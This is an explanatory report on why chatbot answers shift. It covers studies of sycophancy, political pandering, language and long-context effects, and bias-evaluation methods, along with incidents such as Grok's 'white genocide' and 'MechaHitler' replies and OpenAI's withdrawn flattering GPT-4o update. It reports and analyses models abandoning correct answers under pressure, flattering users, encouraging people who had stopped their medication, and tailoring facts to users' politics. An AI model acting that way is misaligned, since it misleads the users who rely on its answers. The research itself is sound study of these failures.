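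All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from prompts about narrow claims, including five that NewsGuard had used. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the Pravda network when nobody else has covered a subject, not because its articles dominate their training data. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its coding rules, and for counting replies that flagged a claim as disinformation.

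The 5 percent figure is probably closer to what users would see, but 13 prompts are too few to settle the matter. The two explanations are also compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps left by reliable outlets, whether or not any developer trains on those articles. According to the study, propagandists can also create data voids deliberately, for example by inventing an incident that no other outlet has heard of. Lawfare describes another route, in which stories from a Russian operation called Storm-1516 pass through so many sites that they appear in ordinary search results. The study does make it unlikely that the network had broadly changed these chatbots' answers about well-covered subjects.

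It also found that about a third of the replies that cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim presented them as one side of "conflicting reports". This treats misinformation as a difference of opinion, a confusion that Cattan and colleagues warn about.

### What the experiments support as good practice

The evidence is strongest for searching. On Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 37 percent without search to 83 percent with it, and Grok 4 Fast's rose from 24 to 83 percent. Neither needed to search for more than 1 percent of the general-knowledge questions, so a chatbot can search when it matters without doing so every time. The decision to search should depend on whether the answer can change, not on whether the user wrote "latest". *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) could help with this decision because it labels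 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and whether that rate depends on circumstances. Until chatbots reliably search when they should, users can add "as of today" to a question.

Chatbots that search also need to judge their sources. Hu and colleagues had models screen each document for relevance and reliability before answering. When the documents included forged pages and the models could see the web addresses, this step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43 to 58 percent and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43 to 59. But it lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 35 to 20 percent, so developers need to test the step on their own model. Users can try something similar. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first reply, and usually gets a better answer.

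When an answer includes a date, the reader can judge whether it still holds. One reply that Cattan and colleagues counted as correct said that 279 people had visited the International Space Station as of March 2024, then gave older totals with their dates. The date should be that of the fact, because a recently published page may contain old information. A date alone is not enough. Perplexity's reply about Maduro included "as of late 2025" but still told the user that the news was false. A chatbot that has not searched should also warn that its answer may be out of date, as Anthropic asks Opus 5 to do in its prompt.

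There is less direct support for having chatbots explain what changed, since none of these experiments measured whether it helps readers. It requires the chatbot to connect the old fact with the new one, which Copilot failed to do. A good answer in May 2025 would have been that Leo XIV was pope, elected on 8 May after Francis died on 21 April. A reader who came across an older article naming Francis would have known why it differed from the chatbot's answer.

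## Experiments and incidents in which answers moved although the facts had not

Chatbots sometimes change their answers when the facts have not changed, as well as failing to update them when the facts have, as when a chatbot still names the old pope. An answer can change because of a user's objection, a long document, signs of the user's politics, the language of the question or an edit by the developer. Only the developer's edit alters the system itself. In the other cases, two people can get different answers from the same model on the same day.

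### Users who insist

Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from post-training, because people who rate replies tend to prefer ones that agree with them. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. After the first reply, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, more firmly each time. Where a question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The researchers left out conversations in which the model had agreed from the start, then counted how often it agreed after the third push.

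| Kind of question | Conversations in which the model ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles in which one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Quantities nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles in which refuting the user takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The same models gave way about ten times as often on contested policies as on established facts. The 77 percent is not an error rate, because people are entitled to make their own choices and it can be reasonable for a model to go along with them.

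On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 35.5 percent of conversations when they could not reliably solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5 percent when they could. So when models gave way, they usually had no answer they could rely on and followed a user who sounded sure. Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort, and neither gave way on any puzzle.

No such check exists for a contested policy, so the result depends on how the developer trained the model. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's policy in 0.4 percent of conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 51.4 percent. The 20 policy questions covered only five topics, and the gap might be smaller with a different list.

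The way the user insisted made little difference. Plain repetition changed the model's answer in 15.0 percent of conversations, fallacies such as false appeals to authority in 12.9 percent, and emotional appeals in 13.2 percent. When a model changed its answer, it did so right after the user's first attempt 84 percent of the time.

How often a chatbot reverses its answer depends partly on whether the user proposes another answer or only objects to the first. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked 11 models whether the narrator's conduct in 240 short moral stories was wrong. Because models sometimes change their answer just from being asked again, they also replayed every conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the rate of reversals in those replays. GPT-5 mini reversed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view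 fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across the models, rankings on the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so which of two chatbots looks firmer on a single sycophancy score can depend on the kind of objection tested.

Huang and Zhang also found that the effect of pressure was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's verdicts already varied between attempts. A user who pushes on a question the model answers inconsistently is therefore much more likely than average to change its answer.

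### Users who argue

Insistence gives a model no new reason to change its answer, but an argument might. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments without insistence. The researchers had models write short arguments for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice exam questions. A model then answered a question in a fresh session, and if it was right, the researchers showed it one of these arguments and asked again. They told the model that the reasoning supported another choice, but not that its own answer was wrong.

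The most stable of the seven models, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5 percent of its correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 percent, and the small Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3 percent. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than one-sentence arguments. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate of abandoned answers by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

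Arguments for wrong answers thus seem far more effective than insistence, which worked on established facts only 1.3 percent of the time. Part of the difference is that the exam questions were harder than most of the facts Yang and colleagues used, and several of the models were smaller or older. Small models also give way to insistence. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model dropped 41.8 percent of its correct answers when a user pushed back, and a Llama model dropped 43.1 percent.

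A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on these tests, but a user who had spotted a real mistake could not correct it. When the two small models started with a wrong answer, the same pushback led them to the right one in only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of cases, so for them it did more harm than good. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes measuring both how often "Are you sure?" turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often a note containing real evidence, from either a neutral source or the user, turns a wrong answer into a right one. The paper argues that training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence, which a single rate would not reveal.

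### Political positions under counterargument

Political questions may have no right answer, so a test can only record whether a model keeps its position. *PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) used 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, such as "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade". Each model responded freely to the statement alone, to the statement with a supporting argument, and to its negation with an argument against it. Another language model had written the arguments as rhetorical questions. A classifier then labelled each response as agreement or disagreement. Kabir and colleagues called a position stable if it stayed the same under argument and unstable if it reversed.

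| First position, and what happened to it | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stable | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Left, unstable | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Right, stable | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Right, unstable | 17.1% | 21.1% |

The left-leaning models reversed 52 percent of their positions, and the right-leaning ones reversed 42 percent. A model's overall leaning was also a poor predictor of its starting position on a single topic, since left-leaning models started on the right on more than a quarter of topics.

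These rates probably overstate how often current chatbots give way. All 12 models were open, mostly small and now old, and Kabir and colleagues had trained three of them to lean right. The rhetorical questions were also meant to compel agreement, so they combined an argument with some pressure. The newer models in the experiment by Yang and colleagues gave way on policy much less often, though they faced insistence rather than a developed argument.

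The unstable positions tended to be those on which a model's answers already varied. Kabir and colleagues asked each question 20 times and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. They then compared unstable topics with stable ones. In a randomly chosen pair, replies on the unstable topic varied more 78 percent of the time for the model where the measure worked best, but only 54 percent of the time for the model where it worked worst, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. When the researchers retrained models to lean right, unstable positions changed more readily than stable ones. A developer could therefore use such a test before retraining to find the political answers most likely to shift by accident.

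### Eighty thousand words of political philosophy

For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues put 80,000 words of conservative philosophy into Grok 4's context window, which holds everything a model can take into account while writing a reply. Grok then changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions, according to AIhub's article about the paper. The article opens by saying that Grok was "trained on" the text, but explains further down that the numbers inside the model stayed the same. A new conversation without the text would therefore start from the old answers.

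Geng and colleagues asked language models to support or oppose 51 political statements about subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. The models then read up to 80,000 words by or about a political thinker or movement and answered again. Half of the 14 reading topics were conservative and half progressive. Across both kinds of reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4 percent, GPT-5 13.5 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0 percent, DeepSeek V3.1 12.2 percent and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7 percent. The answers generally moved toward the views in the text.

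A model could reasonably change its view of gun control after reading good evidence about it. To see whether this was happening, the researchers masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. The shifts did not consistently shrink, which suggests that the general outlook of the text affected the answers more than any information in it. The models may have treated a long conservative book as a sign of what the user wanted to hear. However, the main results don't include a run in which a model read 80,000 neutral words, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation.

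When the models searched the web and took notes, they changed only 1.7 to 10.8 percent of their answers, probably because research tools keep short excerpts instead of whole books. Direct persuasion changed GPT-5's answers more than reading did. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and risky requests, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, and in 72.7 percent when the other model concentrated on giving it relevant facts.

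For most users, a single question in a new chat carries no such risk. The risk is greater for someone who uploads a party manifesto and then asks for a neutral summary of the debate, or who keeps one conversation open for weeks.

### Users whose politics show

A user can also influence an answer without asking for a change. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play users with five political identities, from an anti-establishment progressive to a right-wing populist. The simulated users argued with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, but did not name their ideology. Each conversation ended with the same factual questions to the chatbot, whatever the user's politics.

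One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly denied it in more than 85 percent of conversations with centrists and liberals, but in only about 60 to 70 percent of those with right-wing populists. Grok's rate of denial fell from about 75 percent to about 65 percent. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to all groups almost every time. Its answers about the main cause of global warming did not vary with the user's politics either.

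The softer answers about the election were mostly hedged rather than false. They typically acknowledged "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence, or said there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. This difference in framing could still matter, because the people most likely to believe the claim got the weakest denial.

The best-known result of *AI Pandering*, given in its abstract, is that the chatbots moved towards the user's view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. This is less serious than it sounds, because the user was played by a model that also decided whether it had won the argument, and some of its assigned views were easy to accept, such as that people have a right to question official medical claims. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling, since real people express their politics less clearly than the simulated users did.

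Chatbots that remember their users could carry this effect from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, and they warn that personalised answers could create an echo chamber. Bisbee and colleagues varied only political identity and tone, so their experiment does not measure how much age, sex or race would change an answer.

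### The language of the question

Two people who ask the same thing in different languages may get different political answers. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) chose 60 issues from American and Chinese news, 30 about each country, and combined them with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss. They framed each issue in three ways and used two languages, which made 36,000 prompts. Four models answered all of them, and a fifth graded each reply on a scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

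The table gives the results for issues concerning China. Because every English prompt had a Chinese version, the two sets of grades also show the minimum share of replies that changed category between languages.

| Model | "Only pro" in English | "Only pro" in Chinese | Replies that changed category, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 25% |
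| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10% |

All four models, including the two American ones, were more favourable in Chinese, with the largest differences on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of COVID-19. On issues concerning the United States, between 6 and 19 percent of replies must have changed category. The share of negative replies on these issues rose from 19 to 30 percent in Chinese for the two Chinese models and fell slightly for the two American ones. The list of American issues included items such as closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, so these totals do not directly measure sympathy for the country.

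The models probably learned from Chinese text that discusses these subjects differently, and a reply in Chinese draws more heavily on that text. Some variation in tone is normal when people write for different readers, but a student who asks in Chinese about the treatment of Uyghurs should get the same facts as one who asks in English. Grades for stance do not show whether both students got the same facts.

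The choice of language can also change what researchers conclude about drift. In *Same Model, Different Politics?* (2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave three OpenAI models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test. Lower scores on the test's economic scale are further left.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 |
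| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 |

GPT-4o scored to the right of GPT-3.5 on the English questionnaire but to its left on the Spanish one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the two versions may not be exactly equivalent, so some of the difference may come from the translation.

GPT-5.2 was the furthest left in both languages, whereas Aksoy, Weber and colleagues found newer OpenAI models less left-leaning. One likely reason for the difference is that the Buenos Aires scores are averages over six roles the models had to play, five of them Argentine political types such as a Peronist and a libertarian. The conflict is still a reason to be cautious about the rightward shift that several studies reported.

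### What xAI changed in Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its public replies to posts on the social network X about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that an unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who made the edit. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to require a review before any employee could change them, and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

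In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted posts and removed the line. Four days later it apologised and gave a different explanation, saying that an update to other code had made Grok follow outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. That instruction would have made it especially easy for extremist users to get extremist replies. *AI's Political Architecture*, from the newsletter Free Systems, blames hasty changes that Musk had pushed through.

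xAI released Grok 4 the following day, 9 July, and users soon saw from its displayed search steps that it sometimes looked up Musk's own opinions before answering contested questions. xAI explained that the model, having no opinion of its own, had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought. The company edited the prompt to stop this.

Another change that month was deliberate. The New York Times reported that on 10 July, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day the answer was low birth rates. No new evidence had appeared. The question depends on values, so neither answer is a factual error, but users could not have known that Musk's opinion explained the difference.

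Like Grok, DeepSeek has changed its answers. Lim and Röttger note that it at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later refused them.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without changing its name. OpenAI mentioned subtle changes to how the model responded in its release notes. Within days, users were posting conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

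*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's published rules, and that the company blamed how it had weighted feedback signals. One of the new signals was users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of replies. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that the formal test results looked good and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Ahmed and colleagues complain that OpenAI disclosed little more about its behaviour tests until much later.

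xAI's problem came from changed instructions, which it could reverse within hours by editing text. OpenAI's came from training. A new system prompt could reduce the flattery, but removing it meant going back to an earlier model. In both cases users noticed the problem before the company announced it, largely because the answers were so strange. A change that made a chatbot slightly more favourable to one tax policy would be much harder to notice.

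A subtle change might also have little effect on users. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers made a single undisclosed change to a chatbot's instructions so that it would argue a political position on universal basic income during ordinary use. Few conversations gave it a chance to do so. Participants whose earlier chats had offered more chances had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot argued its position as other participants did, but they were no more persuaded. The researchers add that a company could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and that outsiders could detect this from the replies.

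### What companies disclose

xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, and Anthropic publishes the ones for Claude's apps. In 2025, OpenAI published its Model Spec and release notes, but not ChatGPT's full system prompt. Users can learn from release notes that something has changed, but the notes seldom include enough detail to predict which answers will differ.

According to xAI, the instructions that caused the July incident came from code outside the main prompt, so someone who read only the published prompt would not have seen them. A published prompt also does not show changes made through training, such as OpenAI's update.

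Models also do not always follow the rules their companies publish. Ahmed and colleagues wrote 20 test prompts for each rule in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then had each company's model judge its own replies. Anthropic's model passed about 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Some of the failures were judging errors. For example, replies that explained how to perform CPR were marked down because OpenAI's rule on emergencies asked for only generic advice. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. Even so, users cannot assume that a chatbot will follow its company's published rules when answering a political question.

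A public record of changed answers, modelled on the practice of courts and statistical offices, would include changes caused by both edited prompts and retraining. Testing GPT-4o on a few hundred personal and medical questions would probably have revealed its flattery before release.

### Which causes move answers most

Most of these experiments report the share of answers that changed, so they appear here in rough order from the largest effect to the smallest.

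| Cause | Measured size | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| A written argument for a wrong answer | 17.5% to 97.3% of correct answers abandoned | Seven models, reasoning off |
| A counterargument to an economic position | 42% to 52% of positions reversed | Twelve older open models |
| Chinese instead of English, on issues concerning China | At least 10% to 30% of replies changed category | Four models, two from each country |
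| Reading a long political text | 6.7% to 27.2% of political answers changed | Six models from 2025 |
| The user's apparent politics | About 15 to 25 points fewer flat denials of an election claim, no change on vaccines | GPT-4o |
| Insistence on a contested policy | 13.1% on average, from 0.4% to 51.4% | Eight models from 2026 |
| Insistence on a wrong fact | 1.3% | The same eight models |

This ranking is uncertain because the systems tested differ as much as the causes do. The two largest effects come from experiments that included small or old models, and the two smallest come from an experiment on recent ones. Arguments might rank lower if someone tested them on the models that Yang and colleagues used. The measures are also not equivalent, since a reversal from support to opposition is a bigger change than a move from "mostly pro" to "only pro".

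Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict when a chatbot would give way to pressure from a user. They found that the kind of question mattered about three and a half times as much as the chatbot, and over fifty times as much as how the user applied the pressure. Lim and Röttger found that the language of the prompt changed the stance of replies slightly more than the model's country of origin did.

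The table omits developers' interventions because none of these studies tested Grok or GPT-4o on the same set of questions before and during the incidents. Their effects could be larger or smaller than any listed. The interventions reach far more people, since an edited system prompt applies to every user at once, while a long political text affects only the conversation that contains it.

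## How evaluators can separate factual errors from disputed framing

A chatbot's answer on a political subject can contain factual errors, slanted framing or both. An evaluator can usually find out whether a statement is false by looking it up. Slant is harder to settle, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether an answer is slanted. Most tests of political bias measure things other than factual accuracy, such as which policies a model prefers or whether it helps both sides equally, but readers can easily take a bad score as evidence that the model gets facts wrong.

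### Political questionnaires

Many researchers give models questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test, which several studies of drift used, offers four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Chatbots often decline to choose, so researchers usually tell them to pick one.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues objected to this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that models' answers changed when the models were not forced to choose, when the instruction to choose was worded differently, and when the models could reply in ordinary prose. Rewording the statements also changed the answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues cite this last result in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) as a reason to compare a model's replies to opposing requests instead.

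Suppose a model explains both sides 95 times out of 100 when asked an open-ended question about protectionism. If it has to choose, it may pick "disagree" every time, and the questionnaire will record a firm opinion that few users would see. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that most users don't ask ChatGPT to take multiple-choice tests. A forced choice may still reveal a tendency that affects ordinary replies, for example by changing which argument comes first, but researchers have to show that it does.

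Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, checked whether a questionnaire predicts how models decide on actual policies. The 66 models looked left of centre on 75 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, but on real referendum proposals they agreed most with two parties that Barmettler classes as centrist. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. On a left–right scale, those votes would largely cancel out, making a preference for the status quo look like moderation.

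The questions themselves can also cause confusion. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them outside US politics, and the models nearly always took a side. To test how firm each position was, the researchers also asked a reversed version of each question. For example, they paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?" A model that answers yes to both has not contradicted itself, since both answers are compatible with a two-state solution. The list also mixes value questions, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, with empirical ones, such as whether demands for democracy set off the Arab Spring.

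Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, chose issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power stations, which Germany has closed and France still runs. Models answered on a five-point scale between two policies. They rarely chose the neutral point, were often incoherent, and agreed with one another remarkably often when they did take a position. A left–right score would miss this agreement. But the midpoint could mean "I have no preference", "it depends on the country" or "I won't take a side", so a neutral answer doesn't show whether a model is indifferent or has a considered reason for refusing to judge.

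*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) replaced direct questions with twenty role-played scenarios that develop over several turns. The eight models' responses reflected a somewhat wider range of values in these scenarios than in reply to direct questions. It is unclear how much of this would apply to ordinary use, because a model's responses in a role may reflect the character's values.

### Opposing requests in pairs

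Evaluators can also make the same request from both sides, for example by asking for one essay in favour of the Democratic healthcare policy and another in favour of the Republican one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and scored counterarguments and refusals separately. Phan and colleagues later ran the test on newer models.

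| Developer | Anthropic's results, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95%; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% | Claude Opus 4.7, 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 66% | – |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82% |

Grok's score fell sharply, but the two columns are not strictly comparable. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with xAI's system prompt, and Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the grader.

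Graders also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92 percent of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models differed most over Llama 4's replies. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one reply sounded helpful but said little more than that the issue was complex. In others, one essay was clearly more persuasive than the other.

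The test measures equal treatment, so a model could pass even if it invented a statistic for each essay. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Some of Anthropic's prompts are requests for research that supports a position. If the evidence strongly favours one side, an honest answer will contain less support for the other, and a strict grader may mark it down. The test is therefore better suited to requests that depend on values.

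A model's political leaning is separate from its even-handedness, so a model can favour one side's policies and still write equally good essays for both. Phan and colleagues had models choose between pairs of US policies and placed them on an axis with politicians, whose choices another model had simulated. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, near Joe Biden's −9.4, yet it was even-handed on 90 percent of paired requests. Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, much nearer the middle, with Donald Trump at +9.7, but it was even-handed on only 53 percent.

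### OpenAI's five signs of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks at the manner of single replies. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles. On the border with Mexico, for example, the neutral question concerns its role in security and the economy, while a charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A grader, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, looks for five faults:

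- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models showed more bias in response to strongly worded liberal questions than to strongly worded conservative ones.

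Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that none of the five faults concerns accuracy. He argues that OpenAI measures whether ChatGPT behaves like an opinionated person and then calls the result objectivity. He is right that a calm, balanced reply with a wrong date could get a perfect score. OpenAI could answer that it left accuracy out deliberately, since it says bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct", and a separate test can check the facts. That would justify the method but not the claim that it measures objectivity. The test also leaves out web search, where the choice of sources could slant an answer.

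OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. The total includes replies about recipes and computer code. If one reply in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 10 percent of the political ones.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026, the Washington Post's Schaul put 30 political questions to six models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* and sorted the replies by whether they included left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of replies with only left-leaning arguments was 80 percent for GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for the conservative chatbot Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

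The Post had instructed every model to write at most 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. Anthropic replied that most people do not use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. A critic who repeated the test on two of the models found that the instructions mattered a great deal:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
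|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeat without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Repeat without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without questions about fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources, an idea few Republicans support. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 presented both sides 81 percent of the time. But when the critic used other models to check for any preference between the arguments, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's replies favoured the left at least slightly. The word limit seems to have exaggerated how often GPT-5.5 left out a side, but not to have caused its leaning.

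Short answers are worth testing, since users may ask for them, but evaluators should report the word limit with the result. Scoring answers by whether they present both sides also rewards false balance. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest, and the Post's method counted that as balance. The Decoder adds that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a model could get a more balanced score by becoming less accurate.

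### Consistency scores that rise and fall

Phan and colleagues looked for bias that users would struggle to notice in a single reply. They paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and had models praise and criticise each. When asked to criticise Islam, GPT-5.5 declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms, but it gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity.

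For *sentiment consistency*, a judge model reads both replies in a pair and looks for differences in rhetoric, such as hedging only one side's claims. For *helpfulness consistency*, it grades each reply separately. The scores have gone up and down between releases:

| Model | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 42.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | 31.9% | 52.1% |
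| GPT-5.2 | 50.8% | 35.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Grok 4 | 74.2% | 26.8% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.6% | 47.4% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 82.7% | 37.4% | 60.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.5% | 25.2% | 48.4% |

Newer models are not always more balanced. GPT-5.2 was less balanced than GPT-5, mostly because its replies were less helpful. Its rhetoric was only a little more uneven.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the score averages separate grades. A model that fully helped the left and refused the right would score about the same as one that partially helped everybody. The pairs, which include Karl Marx with Adam Smith and empathy with logic, are also debatable, because there is no reason to assume that both members of a pair deserve equal praise and blame. If one of two politicians has made more false statements, an accurate account will be harsher on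 that one.

Results also depend on which model acts as the judge. Phan and colleagues had four models judge six leading models. By average score, the judge from OpenAI ranked OpenAI's model first and the judge from DeepSeek ranked DeepSeek's first, but the judge from Anthropic ranked Anthropic's last. All four judges ranked a small model that the researchers had trained for consistency above the other six.

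### Separate scores for accuracy and neutrality

Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, had experts rate eight free chatbots on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries. The experts scored neutrality, factuality, balance and tone separately, each from 1 to 5. Other experts had written a short reference text on each topic.

Replies could be neutral in language but still unbalanced. Neutrality and tone scores were high nearly everywhere, but balance scores were only 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. For example, many replies on French secularism described the principle and the headscarf debate in measured language but omitted the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that people were arguing about. Factuality scores were lowest in Mexico, Romania and Colombia, at 3.75 to 3.81, compared with 4.38 in Brazil and Egypt.

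These scores reflect the judgment of a few experts per country and cover chatbots from 2025. The "factuality" score also covers precision, so a vague reply may lose points without containing an error. The study averages all four scores into an overall one, which can hide factual errors. A reply with errors that scored 5 for neutrality, 5 for tone, 4 for balance and 2 for factuality would still get 4 out of 5 overall.

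### Does training for truthfulness make models lean left?

Scores for factual accuracy and political framing may be related even when evaluators measure them separately. Fulay and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on collections of true and false statements, mostly about everyday and scientific facts. A reward model scores a chatbot's draft replies during post-training, so its scores can influence what the chatbot learns to write. The researchers then used the reward models to score over 13,000 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, with each pair on the same topic. The left-leaning statements tended to score higher. The gap was especially large on climate, energy and labour unions, and small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

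One explanation is that the evidence favours the left on some of these subjects. This is plausible for climate change, where politicians from one American party have disputed the science more often. This explanation does not account for a preference between two statements about what the government should do, since neither is true or false. But many such statements rest on factual assumptions, such as that a policy will reduce poverty, and a reward model may be responding to those assumptions.

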